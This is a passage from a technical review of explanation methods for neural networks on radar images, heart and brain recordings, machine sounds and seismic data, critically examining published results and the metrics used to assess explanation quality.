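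Newer data have the same problem. ATRNet-STAR contains 40 kinds of civilian vehicle in five scenes, and Shaya reached 63.3% accuracy on its standard split with the vehicles removed, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The background became misleading when the test images came from unfamiliar scenes, where a network trained on complete images scored 22.8% and one given only the area around the vehicle scored 30.8%.

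A heatmap that marks the grass can therefore accurately describe a bad model. Shaya cites a 2018 study by Heiligers and Huizing in which Grad-CAM showed a network relying on clutter for six of the ten MSTAR classes. A developer who saw those maps would have reason to change the training data. If a method always highlighted the vehicle, the developer would not notice the problem until the network failed somewhere else.

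### Multiplying the heatmap by the picture

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Matching CAM*, argue that methods designed for photographs fit radar targets badly because radar images have low resolution, much noise and a small target. Their remedy keeps the channel weights $\alpha_k$ of an existing method, usually XGrad-CAM, a variant that gives more weight to gradients where the feature map is strong. They resize each feature map and the radar image to a common intermediate size, rescale both to run from 0 to 1, and multiply them cell by cell. With $\tilde A^k$ for the resized feature maps, $\tilde I$ for the resized image and $\mathrm{Up}$ for the final enlargement, the heatmap is

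$$H=\sum_k\alpha_k\,\mathrm{Up}\bigl(\tilde A^k\odot\tilde I\bigr)=\mathrm{Up}\Bigl(\tilde I\odot\sum_k\alpha_k\tilde A^k\Bigr).$$

The second form follows because every feature map is multiplied by the same image and enlarging the maps is a linear operation. Self-Matching CAM is therefore an ordinary coarse heatmap multiplied once by the image. The sharp outline of the vehicle comes from the image, and only the coarse heatmap comes from the network.

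This multiplication can reverse the coarse heatmap's ranking of two regions. In their rescaled images, Li and colleagues used brightness ratios of 11 to 14 decibels, which make an average vehicle pixel about four times as bright as an average clutter pixel. If the coarse heatmap gives a patch of clutter 0.9 and the vehicle 0.3, and their brightness values are 0.2 and 0.8, the products are 0.18 and 0.24. The vehicle now appears more important, although the coarse heatmap scored the clutter three times as high. The effect is even stronger for shadows. Their brightness is close to zero, so the finished map will show almost nothing there even if the network depends on the shadow's shape.

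Feng and colleagues tested the method on 2,636 MSTAR images with AlexNet, an older convolutional network that reached 98.52% accuracy. In one test they blacked out the highlighted region, and in another they blacked out everything else. Each time, they measured what share of its confidence the network lost.

| Method | Loss without the highlighted region (higher is better) | Loss with only the highlighted region (lower is better) |
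|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.965 | 0.643 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.476 | 0.417 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.963 | 0.576 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.492 | 0.581 |
| Score-CAM | 0.998 | 0.613 |
| Self-Matching CAM | 0.968 | 0.002 |

Self-Matching CAM and Grad-CAM score almost the same on the first test. Self-Matching CAM does far better on the second, and that result alone would be good evidence that the network needs only the vehicle to classify an image. But the same paper reports that the original network could not classify images masked in this way, whichever heatmap was used to make the mask. The two results are hard to reconcile, since a network that keeps 99.8% of its confidence should also keep its accuracy.

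Feng and colleagues suggest that the failure occurred because the original network had learned "coincident" information unrelated to the target, much as a network might tell men from women by the colour of their clothes. If they are right, a heatmap that outlines the vehicle misrepresents what that network relied on. They trained a second network on images masked with Self-Matching CAM, and it scored above 95% on both masked and complete images. This result supports using the method to remove backgrounds from training data, but it is weaker evidence that the method explains a network's decisions, because any accurate outline of the vehicle might have worked as well.

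Feng and colleagues did not compare their maps with simple target extractors, arguing that edge detection and similar techniques do not use the network's feature maps. The comparison would be informative for that very reason. If a brightness threshold produced the same outline and test scores, we could learn little about the network from the scores. Another easy check would be to multiply the picture by the coarse map of an untrained network.

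A follow-up, *SC-SM CAM* (Feng, Ji and colleagues, 2021), measures the distance between every pair of feature maps, sorts the maps into four groups by spectral clustering, and adds up each group before the multiplication. Feng, Ji and colleagues expect this to concentrate the highlighting on the target despite speckle, and to save time by replacing hundreds of multiplications with four. The method took 0.449 seconds per image instead of 0.863. Factoring the picture out of the sum, as in the formula above, would reduce the multiplications to one without any clustering.

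Feng and colleagues compared the highlighted area with a hand-drawn outline of the vehicle on ten images. The score is the overlap divided by the combined area, so 1 is a perfect match. The average score was 0.16 for Grad-CAM, 0.47 for Self-Matching CAM and 0.63 for the clustering method. Another version, which grouped feature maps by their position in the network's list, averaged 0.57 and beat Self-Matching CAM on nine images, although Feng and colleagues say that neighbouring positions have no particular relationship. If arbitrary grouping improves the score, the score is a poor guide to how well a heatmap reflects the network.

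Feng and colleagues also restored pixels to a black image in order of importance and tracked a classification score, where 0.5 means random guessing. The clustering method peaked at 0.906 with 15% of the pixels restored, while Self-Matching CAM peaked at 0.803 with 30%. But the clustering method's score fell to 0.267 at 60% before climbing to 0.886 at 80%. Adding real image content should not make a network worse than chance. They attribute the drop to strange edges in the partly restored images, but those edges could have influenced the early peaks too.

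### Stability and small files

In 2022, Su, Cui and colleagues, in *Explainable Analysis of Deep Learning Methods for SAR Image Classification*, compared eight existing methods instead of designing another. They trained ResNet101 on OpenSARUrban, a collection of satellite radar images of ten urban categories from 21 Chinese cities. Accuracy was about 84% in each of two polarisations. Their main measure, Max-Sensitivity, is the largest change in the heatmap $\Phi$ that a small change to the input can cause:

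$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)\|.$$

Occlusion was the most stable method, with values of 0.018 and 0.020 in the two polarisations, and Grad-CAM was the least stable, at 0.453 and 0.494. Su and colleagues also measured compactness by the size of the heatmap's image file, which was about 4 kilobytes for occlusion and 15 for Grad-CAM. They call occlusion the most reliable method but acknowledge that its maps have low resolution.

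Neither measure tests whether a map shows what the network relies on. A program that drew the same circle in the middle of every image would have a Max-Sensitivity of zero and produce a very small file. A faithful map should also change when a small change to the input alters the network's reasoning, so perfect stability can be a fault. Occlusion also has a built-in advantage, because it covered squares of 15 by 15 pixels in overlapping steps, and averaging over large squares smooths the map. In one case, Su and colleagues' judgement by eye disagreed with the stability scores. They considered deconvolution, which traces a network's response back to the input, the least interpretable of the eight methods, although it was about as stable as integrated gradients.

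### Adding clutter until the decision changes

Cui and colleagues take a different approach to the channel weights. They object that each of Score-CAM's masks, though meant to test one channel, disturbs all the others too. Their method, SCC-CAM, adds artificial clutter to the whole image and strengthens it until the network changes its answer. If $f_j(x)$ is the activation of channel $j$ and $\delta^*$ the clutter that tips the decision, the channel's weight before rescaling is

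$$c_j=\frac{f_j(x)-f_j(x+\delta^*)}{f_j(x)}.$$

Channels that have lost most of their activation by then get the most weight. The clutter follows a Rayleigh distribution, a standard model for the amplitude of single-look radar clutter. Cui and colleagues add it instead of multiplying because they mistakenly believe that the sum of two Rayleigh variables is also Rayleigh, which would keep the altered image realistic. The mean of a Rayleigh distribution is always 1.91 times its standard deviation, but for the sum of two independent, equally strong Rayleigh variables the ratio is 2.7. Adding the complex-valued echoes before taking their amplitude would preserve the Rayleigh distribution.

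The weights also favour the vehicle even when the network has learned to rely on the background. Suppose the added clutter lowers a vehicle channel from 10 to 4 and raises a grass channel from 5 to 8. Their values of $c_j$ are 0.6 and −0.6, which rescaling turns into 1 and 0. The grass channel then disappears from the heatmap, however much the original decision depended on it.

SCC-CAM's heatmaps don't always exclude the background. With ResNet18, the method highlighted the vehicle, its shadow and the surrounding ground, but with VGG16 and a small purpose-built network it concentrated on the vehicle. A useful explanation might reveal this kind of difference between networks, but nobody checked whether the difference was real by removing the background clutter.

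Cui and colleagues kept only the highlighted region of each MSTAR test image and measured the model's average loss of confidence, in per cent, where a lower figure is better.

| Network | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM | SCC-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 59.6 | 59.0 | 57.2 |
| ResNet18 | 60.5 | 55.9 | 52.8 |
| Small network | 46.0 | 43.3 | 42.1 |

SCC-CAM also did best on 120 test images of ships, beating Score-CAM by 0.3 to 4.2 points. These gains are consistent but small. The test measures the network's behaviour more directly than a comparison with the vehicle's outline does. The losses are large, so either much of the evidence lies outside the highlighted region or the black fill disturbs the network.

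Larger regions lose less confidence, so Cui and colleagues propose multiplying each loss by the fraction of the image that the region covers. This overcorrects by favoring small regions. A useless region that covers 1% of the image and loses all the confidence would score 1%, better than SCC-CAM's best result of 1.53%.

They also retrained the networks on the highlighted regions alone. Accuracy on MSTAR was 76% to 81% with SCC-CAM's regions and 75% to 80% with Score-CAM's, compared with 96% to 98% for networks trained on complete images. These results show how much class information the regions contain, but a retrained network may use that information differently from the original network.

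### Two sets of weights

The most recent of these designs, MS-CAM, combines Self-Matching CAM with weights for individual cells (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images*). It multiplies each feature map by its positive gradients, cell by cell, then resizes and rescales the result and multiplies it by the radar image. It then adds up the maps, weighting each one by Grad-CAM's averaged gradients or another method's channel weights. The cell weights are meant to suppress background noise, and multiplying by the radar image is meant to preserve the target's detail.

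At the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet, the cell weights have little effect. Global average pooling makes the gradient identical in every cell of a feature map, so the first multiplication only scales the map by a constant. If the next step rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, that constant cancels out. The weights then only remove feature maps with negative gradients, which count against the class. Removing these maps could explain why MS-CAM's highlighting covers targets more completely than Self-Matching CAM's, but it also hides evidence a user might want to see.

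Sun and colleagues trained ResNet50 on 3,200 images of ships and aircraft from the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3. They compared MS-CAM with five other methods by eye on 14 images. They report that MS-CAM covered nearly the whole target and highlighted ships' bows and sterns and the pipelines on oil tankers. They did not test faithfulness. A standard ResNet50 reduces a 512-pixel image to a final grid of 16 by 16 cells, so at resolutions of 1 to 3 metres each cell is 32 to 96 metres wide. If the maps come from that layer, the pipelines are visible because they are bright in the underlying radar image.

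At earlier layers the grid is finer and the gradients vary from cell to cell, so the cell weights can add information from the network. Sun and colleagues found that MS-CAM's maps were less noisy at these layers than Layer-CAM's, which also weights each cell separately but doesn't multiply the result by the picture. Comparing MS-CAM's maps with and without that multiplication would show how much of the improvement comes from the network.

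Sun and colleagues also used MS-CAM to draw boxes around ships and aircraft with a network trained only on class labels. They kept the pixels above a set fraction of the heatmap's maximum, such as 45%, and drew a box around the largest connected area, though the best threshold varied between images. A tight fit to the target is the right standard for this task because the box can be checked against the ship's known position. It doesn't matter here whether the network recognised the ship by its hull or by the water around it.

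## How do standard methods perform on heart, brain, sound and seismic recordings?

Researchers who study heartbeats, brain waves, machine noise or earthquakes mostly use Grad-CAM, SHAP and similar methods unchanged from a software library. Several groups have tested how well this works, but their tests measure different things. SmoothGrad, which averages a network's gradients over many noisy copies of the input, came first in two tests on heart recordings and last in a test on machine sounds.

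### Twelve methods on one heartbeat

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity from several directions, called leads. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, collected 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients at a hospital in Utrecht. They trained 90 networks to detect nine diagnoses, with ten networks per diagnosis that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks' average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. AUROC is the chance that a network scores a random patient with the diagnosis above a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The researchers ran twelve attribution methods on a test set of 1,351 ECGs.

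The methods often gave different explanations for the same network and ECG. Integrated gradients averaged over noisy inputs correlated at 0.96 with GradientSHAP, a gradient-based version of SHAP, but correlations between different families of methods were uniformly low. Arends and colleagues don't consider this an error, since the methods compute different quantities. But a cardiologist's impression of a network depends heavily on which method the developer chose.

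Arends and colleagues next compared each method's maps for the same diagnosis across the ten networks. The average correlation ranged from 0.29 for Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a finer gradient map, to 0.82 for SmoothGrad. Most methods fell between 0.41 and 0.65. The researchers treat low values as a weakness, citing the principle that equivalent networks should get the same explanation. But that principle applies to networks that give the same output for every input. Ten networks with similar accuracy can rely on different parts of the heartbeat, and if they do, faithful maps should differ. The low values matter more to someone searching for new signs of disease, because a pattern found in one network may not appear in the next.

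High consistency doesn't prove faithfulness either. When Arends and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, most methods' maps lost all correlation with the originals, but the maps from SmoothGrad, plain gradients and guided backpropagation kept some of their original pattern even after every layer was random. A map that depends partly on the shape of the ECG or the design of the network will look similar across all ten networks, because they share both. The software may also contribute, because Captum, the library that Arends and colleagues used, returns the absolute size of plain gradients by default, and all-positive maps can keep a common outline whatever the weights are. For example, points near the ends of a recording reach fewer filters and so tend to have small gradients.

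SmoothGrad also did best when Arends and colleagues altered the ECGs. They replaced the highest-ranked 1% of data points with values interpolated from the neighbouring points, plus random noise, and repeated this until they had changed 30% of the data. AUROC fell to about 0.50 with SmoothGrad's ranking, 0.65 with three other methods and 0.75 with most of the rest. It was still 0.92 with Grad-CAM's ranking, so Arends and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM has a weaker connection to what the network relies on.

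The shape of the maps may explain part of this gap. The network combines the leads in its first layer, so Grad-CAM can produce only one curve over time for all of them, and its highest-scoring points come in long runs. Gradient maps can highlight isolated points. Interpolation nearly restores an isolated point in a smooth signal, so most of the change at that point comes from the added noise, which may disrupt the network wherever it is added. An AUROC of 0.50 with 70% of the data intact is consistent with this. Replacing points at random would show how much of the drop comes from the noise alone.

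Two design choices limit how far the results apply. Arends and colleagues ran the weight randomisation on a single network, which detected atrial fibrillation. They also gave the networks a median beat, one representative heartbeat computed from each ten-second recording. A median beat omits most of the rhythm, but irregular timing is a main sign of atrial fibrillation, and heart rate defines two of the other diagnoses. The networks must have used indirect signs of these conditions, and the methods might perform differently on full recordings.

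### Simulated brain signals

Nobody knows the correct map for a real ECG. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, avoided this problem by simulating one-second, 62-channel electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. They trained small convolutional networks on three tasks: recognising brief pulses that differed mainly in timing, recognising bursts of four different frequencies, and telling activity in the left half of the brain from activity in the right. They repeated each task at five noise levels and compared twelve explanation methods.

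DeepLIFT did best overall, with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and gradient times input close behind. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal point out that LRP and gradient times input produce nearly the same map in networks of this kind, so they don't count as separate confirmations. All three methods' maps also changed when the researchers shuffled the training labels or randomised the weights. Maps of plain gradients changed little, although plain gradients were the most common method in the 33 EEG studies they reviewed.

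Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests but located pulses poorly in time. The network halves its time axis four times, so one step of its final map covers 16 samples, or 64 milliseconds, which is longer than the shortest pulses (about 50 milliseconds). Grad-CAM was much better at locating them across the scalp, where it was among the most accurate methods until the noise became heavy. That result requires a network that keeps the electrodes separate up to the layer Grad-CAM uses, and many EEG networks combine them earlier.

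The frequency task is a weak test of whether a map finds the right frequency, because its score was the share of attribution that fell within the burst, which measures only timing. Bursts lasted 400 to 600 milliseconds of a one-second recording, so a map that spread attribution evenly across the recording would score roughly 0.5. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal counted any score above 0.55 as good.

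All three tasks also assume that a correct map marks where the researchers put the signal, but a network can get useful information from places with no signal.

### Channels that contain only noise

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a case with two channels. The first records a signal $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, and the second records only the disturbance. The best model subtracts the second from the first:

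$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d,\qquad f(x)=x_1-x_2=s.$$

The second channel is a suppressor variable, a feature that has no statistical relationship with the target but helps a model cancel noise in another feature. Suppose $s$ and $d$ are independent and normally distributed, with means of zero and variances of 1 and 9. In one recording, $s=1$ and $d=3$, so the channels read 4 and 3.

| | Channel 1 (signal and noise) | Channel 2 (noise only) |
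|---|---|---|
| Variation in the signal that the channel explains alone | 10% | 0% |
| Credit from integrated gradients (zero baseline) or marginal SHAP | 4 | −3 |
| Credit from conditional SHAP | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

Integrated gradients and marginal SHAP give channel 2 almost as much weight as channel 1. On a heatmap of absolute scores, both channels would look important, and a neuroscientist might conclude that the signal came from two places. But the map is faithful to the model, which does depend on channel 2. An engineer needs to know this, because if the second sensor failed and returned zero, the model's output would jump from 1 to 4.

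Conditional SHAP doesn't solve the problem, although it is better suited than marginal SHAP to questions about which channels carry information. The expected output is 0.4 given channel 1 alone, and adding channel 2 raises it to 1. Conditional SHAP credits channel 2 with half of that increase, or 0.3, because channel 2 is informative in combination with channel 1.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the target. By that definition, every attribution in the table is wrong about channel 2. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes this as a failing of many popular methods and notes that for linear models, gradient methods and LRP return the model's weights, which here are 1 and −1. The definition suits a scientist who wants to know where a signal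 comes from, but it would hide from a developer an input the model depends on. It therefore works better as a definition for the scientist's question than as a general standard for explanations.

For a linear model, the scientist can answer their question using the last row of the table, which measures how strongly each channel varies with the model's output and correctly finds the signal only in channel 1. Trocellier, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models*, converted the weights of a linear EEG classifier in a similar way, because the weight on an electrode may reflect either the brain signal or noise that the classifier needs to remove. A deep network has no single set of weights to convert in this way.

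Suppressors are likely in EEG because every electrode records a mixture of many sources, some of them noise. In the simulated tests, a method would have scored lower for correctly showing that a network used a distant electrode to cancel noise. This scoring may have favoured Grad-CAM across the scalp, because Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero and the true signal reached every electrode to some degree. Its good score there is stronger evidence that it finds brain activity than that it shows how the network weights the electrodes.

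### Later tests on EEG

Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman (2026), in *EEG-PRISM*, tested four attribution methods on five networks, including three that other researchers had already trained on large collections of EEGs. EEG-PRISM converts maps over time and electrodes into maps over frequencies and brain regions. In simulated recordings where each class had its own frequency band, the maps showed the correct band 94% to 100% of the time. They showed the correct brain region, out of five, 60% to 69% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

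These scores are weaker evidence about the networks than they appear. The conversion multiplies by the strength of each frequency, so it shares the weakness of the cosine detector's frequency map. Shama and colleagues built each recording from oscillations in its own class's band, so almost any network would have produced the right answer. The regions were unrelated to the classes, so telling them apart would not have helped the networks classify the recordings. The right comparison for both scores would be a map of the estimated brain activity made without any network.

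Shama and colleagues also applied the method to networks that detect epileptic seizures in real recordings. The region with the most attribution matched the doctors' account of where the seizure began about half the time. That is better than always choosing the right posterior region, which would be correct for 45 of the 124 patients (36%), but again the estimated brain activity alone might do as well as the maps.

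Göktepe-Kavis, Aellen and colleagues (2025), in *What does my network learn?*, compared plain gradients with Grad-CAM on real EEGs from people who looked at pictures or heard tones. They scored each map by its correlation with the size of the recorded EEG response. On the picture task with EEGNet, a network designed for EEG, Grad-CAM applied to the first layer scored 0.72 and plain gradients scored 0.39. But a map that copied the size of the EEG response would score a perfect 1, so the score measures how plausible a map looks, not whether it shows what the network used. First-layer maps also have an advantage on this measure because that layer is closest to the input.

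Grad-CAM's score on EEGNet was zero to fifteen decimal places from the second layer onwards, probably because that layer merges the electrodes, as Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal warned. The map then has the same value at every electrode and can't correlate with anything that varies across the scalp. Applying Grad-CAM to the first layer restores the detail, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from early layers of image networks separated classes less well.

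*EEG-Xplain* (2026) reports that no attribution method did best for every combination of network and task, and that temporal fidelity was generally low. This weakens the case for choosing one method for all EEG work. *Inferring Arm Movement Direction from EEG Signals Using Explainable Deep Learning*, for example, uses DeepLIFT because a benchmark had ranked it best for EEG.

Maps can still help researchers find a real fault. Trocellier and colleagues studied networks that detect whether a person is imagining moving their left or right hand. In these experiments, an arrow on a screen shows people which hand to imagine moving, so a network might detect their response to the arrow instead of the imagined movement. The researchers trained each network on recordings that began when the arrow appeared, and again on recordings of the same length that began half a second later.

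Including the arrow raised a convolutional network's accuracy by 12.6 percentage points in a data set of 85 people and by 5.4 points in another of 54. For a larger pre-trained network, the gains were 8.9 and 5.3 points. In the first data set, the attribution maps for recordings with the arrow highlighted the first half-second and electrodes over the parietal region, towards the back of the head. Without the arrow, the convolutional network's maps highlighted the whole recording and electrodes over the motor cortex. Three attribution methods showed these patterns, and the change in accuracy is separate evidence for the timing.

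The evidence about electrodes is less clear. In the first data set, Trocellier and colleagues retrained the convolutional network without any of the three parietal electrodes, and including the arrow still raised accuracy by 9.2 points. The new network may have used the response to the arrow in neighbouring electrodes, which pick up some of the same activity. The experiment shows that the information is available from other electrodes, but the original map could still be right about the original network.

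### Removing frequencies from machine noise

The same distinction affects a test on machine sounds in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (Buck, Cosma and colleagues, 2026). Their network learned from the normal sounds of 14 kinds of machine, such as fans and valves, and gives each new recording an anomaly score that rises with its distance from normal. Buck and colleagues divided the spectrogram into five 1,600 Hz frequency bands. They set each band to zero in turn and compared the change in the anomaly score with the band's average attribution. A rank correlation of 1 means that the bands fall in the same order whether ranked by attribution or by effect on the score.

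| Method | Overall correlation | Plain average over machines | Lowest machine | Highest machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.82 | 0.529 | 0.976 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.44 | −0.253 | 0.922 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.530 | 0.49 | 0.353 | 0.949 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.38 | 0.090 | 0.751 |

Buck and colleagues' overall figures give extra weight to correlations close to 1 or −1. A plain average of their per-machine results puts integrated gradients ahead of Grad-CAM, so the order of those two methods means little. The variation in Grad-CAM's results between machines matters more. It worked well for a toy car and a toy tank, but tended to rank the bands in the wrong order for a toy train. The reported p-values don't help separate real differences from chance. SmoothGrad's correlation of 0.751 for valves has a p-value of 0.542, while its correlation of 0.090 for bandsaws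 has a p-value below 0.001.

Occlusion's clear lead is partly built into the test, as Buck and colleagues acknowledge, because both occlusion and the test cover parts of the spectrogram and record the change in output. The type of network adds to this advantage, since an anomaly detector responds to anything unusual, including a silent band in a machine's noise. Both occlusion and the test may therefore measure how strongly the network reacts to a gap, which can differ from how much it relied on the original sound. Loudness may also have influenced the maps. Buck and colleagues note that all four methods favoured the low and middle frequencies, which usually have the most energy. Comparing the maps with a ranking of the bands by loudness alone would show whether the maps add anything.

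Buck and colleagues also leave unclear which network their test measured. In their overview, they say they retrained the network after removing each band, but where they define the change in score in detail, they mention only setting the band to zero. Suppose a faulty fan whines at both 1,000 and 5,000 Hz, and the original network uses only the lower whine. Zeroing the lowest band would change that network's score sharply. But a network retrained without that band could use the higher whine and do just as well, so the band would seem unimportant. The result after retraining depends on what the remaining bands offer as well as what the original network used, so it can penalise a map that describes the original network correctly.

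In a separate experiment on detection performance, Buck and colleagues did retrain the network after removing frequency bands. For one group of machines, AUROC fell from 73.5% to 63.0% without the lowest band and rose to 76.8% without the highest. The original network may still have relied on the highest band and performed worse as a result. A faithful map would then highlight that band even though removing it improves detection.

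### SHAP as an earthquake detector

Abdullin, Anikiev and Bin Waheed (2025), in *Explainable AI for microseismic event detection*, used explanations to make decisions. They studied PhaseNet, a network that estimates at each moment whether a P wave or the slower S wave is arriving. They used 30-second recordings of ground motion near hydraulic fracturing sites in British Columbia, with separate components for east, north and vertical movement. The test set had 4,500 recordings of small earthquakes and 4,500 of noise.

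Abdullin and colleagues judged by eye that Grad-CAM's maps peaked around the arrival times analysts had marked by hand, and were more diffuse for weaker events. PhaseNet's output also peaks at those times, which leaves the same doubt as Banerjee and Daou's flood heatmaps did.

Each recording has about 3,000 samples per component, so Abdullin and colleagues had to use much coarser features for SHAP. They treated each whole component as one feature and used zeros for missing components, which let them compute exact Shapley values with eight runs of the network per recording. The table also gives detection performance as F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of events detected.

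| | East | North | Vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of contribution to P-wave detection | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Share of events where it contributes most to P-wave detection | 15.1% | 35.2% | 49.7% |
| Average size of contribution to S-wave detection | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| F1 using only this component | 0.945 | 0.947 | 0.882 |

Abdullin and colleagues conclude that PhaseNet relies on vertical movement for P waves and horizontal movement for S waves, as seismologists would expect. The figures support the claim about S waves. For P waves, the vertical component ranks first most often, but its average contribution is the smallest of the three components. It also ranks first in 51.4% of the noise recordings, so its lead isn't specific to P waves. Removing the vertical component raised F1 slightly, from 0.964 to 0.972.

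Abdullin and colleagues then used the SHAP values to decide which recordings contain an earthquake. The standard rule accepts a recording if the highest probability of either a P or an S wave exceeds 0.87. The new rule averages the absolute values of six SHAP contributions, three for each type of wave, and accepts the recording if the result is at least 0.18. Missed earthquakes fell from 186 to 140, while false alarms rose from 45 to 50. They report that F1 rose from 0.97 to 0.98, but the counts give 0.974 and 0.979, so rounding doubles the apparent gain. The SHAP rule outperformed the standard rule in 86% of 50 repetitions with different random samples.

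Abdullin and colleagues describe the rule as a gate that filters out unconvincing detections. A filter can only reject detections, so it couldn't have reduced the number of missed earthquakes. The new rule replaces the old one, and its success may have little to do with explanation. Shapley values sum to the difference between the output for the full input and the output for a blank one. Let $P$ and $S$ be the highest probabilities of the two waves, and $P_0$ and $S_0$ the same values for a blank recording. If all six contributions $\phi_k$ are positive, as most large ones were for real events, their average is

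$$\frac16\sum_{k=1}^{6}|\phi_k|=\frac{(P-P_0)+(S-S_0)}{6}.$$

The rule then just adds the P and S probabilities, apart from a constant. If the blank recording gives values near zero, a threshold of 0.18 requires the two probabilities to sum to at least 1.08. A faint earthquake with a probability of 0.6 for each wave passes this rule but fails the old one, which uses only the larger value. Combining evidence from both waves is sensible, and it can be done without SHAP values.

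The same reasoning may explain why the new rule performed better in noise. When Abdullin and colleagues added pump noise twice as strong as the original signal, F1 was about 0.75 with the SHAP rule and 0.66 with the standard one. A rule that adds the two probabilities would be the obvious comparison in both tests. It would need only one run of the network per recording instead of eight, which matters for a detector that runs continuously.

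The false alarms matter more in continuous monitoring than in a test set that is half earthquakes. A quiet day contains 2,880 recordings of 30 seconds. At the measured rates, the standard rule would raise about 29 false alarms a day and the SHAP rule about 32.

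## Do the tests of explanation quality need adapting too?

A test of a heatmap can rest on the same assumptions about photographs as the method that produced it. If a heatmap highlighted the blacked-out rectangle of farmland, a deletion test would count the rise from 0.90 to 0.99 against the heatmap, even if the network had relied on that rectangle. Klotz and colleagues therefore examined ten quality metrics as well as five explanation methods: occlusion, LIME, Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

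### What the five families of metrics assume

| Family | What it checks | Assumption that suits many photographs | Where the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The output changes when highlighted regions disappear | The evidence is in a few places, and the replacement value is neutral | Land cover that repeats across a scene |
| Robustness | The map stays similar when the input changes slightly | Noise adds to the signal and is equally strong everywhere | Radar speckle |
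| Localisation | Highlighted pixels fall on the labelled object | The object is smaller than the image and contains the evidence | Classes that fill the image |
| Complexity | The map concentrates on few pixels | A few distinctive parts identify a class | Forests and fields |
| Randomisation | The map depends on the learned weights or on the class | Different classes have different evidence | Labels that occur together, such as ships and sea |

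For faithfulness, one of the metrics is Iterative Removal of Features (IROF), a deletion test that removes whole segments of the image. If $x^{(\kappa)}$ is the image without its $\kappa$ highest-scoring segments,

$$\mathrm{IROF}=1-\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{\kappa=0}^{K}\frac{f(x^{(\kappa)})}{f(x)}.$$

A fast fall in confidence gives a high score. The formula printed in Klotz and colleagues' paper leaves out the subtraction from 1, although they treat high scores as good.

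The Local Lipschitz Estimate, a robustness metric, finds the largest change in the map $\Phi$ relative to a small change $\delta$ in the input:

$$\mathrm{LLE}=\max_{\delta}\frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x+\delta)\|}{\|\delta\|}.$$

A lower score is better. The user has to choose what kind of noise to add, and Klotz and colleagues advise using noise that the sensor could produce. In a radar image, speckle grows with the signal, so added noise that barely shows in a bright field can be twice the natural variation in a dark one. Multiplying the image by random speckle would keep the noise in proportion to the natural variation in both fields.

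Localisation metrics compare the map with a human label. Top-K Intersection takes the set $I_K$ of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels and computes the share that falls inside the labelled region $S$:

$$\mathrm{TKI}=\frac{|I_K\cap S|}{K}.$$

If the class fills the image, $S$ contains every pixel, so $I_K\cap S=I_K$ and the score is $K/K=1$ for any map. The problem is milder when the class covers only part of the image, but a map of random numbers still scores, on average, the fraction covered. A score of 0.8 is therefore worse than random for a forest covering 90% of the scene and far better than random for a ship covering 1%.

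Complexity metrics favour concentrated maps. One of them is the entropy of the scores,

$$\mathrm{CO}=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is pixel $j$'s share of the total absolute score. A map spread evenly over $n$ pixels has an entropy of $\ln n$. That is 9.6 for a forest filling an image of 120 by 120 pixels and 5.0 for an object of 144 pixels, so the forest's map counts as more complex even though "all of it" is a simple explanation. A related metric, Sparseness, gave 0.08 to an occlusion map that highlighted a whole forest and 0.47 to an LRP map that highlighted one small area. Higher means sparser. Klotz and colleagues call the LRP map misleading, which may be right, but they didn't check whether the network relied on that area.

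For randomisation, Klotz and colleagues used a version of the randomisation test that measures how much more varied the map's scores become when random weights replace the learned ones:

$$\mathrm{MPRT}=\frac{\xi(\Phi_{\text{random}})-\xi(\Phi)}{\xi(\Phi)}.$$

Here $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores. They consider this family the least dependent on image type, because it alters the network instead of the data. Their other randomisation metric, Random Logit, compares the maps for two classes and gives a better score when they differ. A correct map can therefore score badly if the network uses the same water as evidence for both "ship" and "sea".

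### Measuring the reliability of a metric

Klotz and colleagues trained ResNets on three collections of optical satellite images and scored the explanation methods on 1,024 test images from each. BigEarthNet has ten spectral bands and 10-metre pixels, DeepGlobe has ordinary colour and half-metre pixels, and Five Billion Pixels has ordinary colour, a near-infrared band and 4-metre pixels. The average number of labels per image ranges from 1.7 to 3 across the collections.

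They then tested the metrics with MetaQuantus, a framework that Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, designed for cases where nobody knows the correct explanation. MetaQuantus adds noise to the input or to the network's weights. A minor perturbation leaves the predicted label unchanged, while a disruptive one changes it. Four numbers between 0 and 1 describe how a metric responds:

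- the similarity of its scores before and after a minor perturbation, given as the p-value of a statistical test
- the difference in its scores after a disruptive perturbation, given as 1 minus the p-value
- how often it ranks the explanation methods in the same order after a minor perturbation
- how often its scores get worse after a disruptive perturbation

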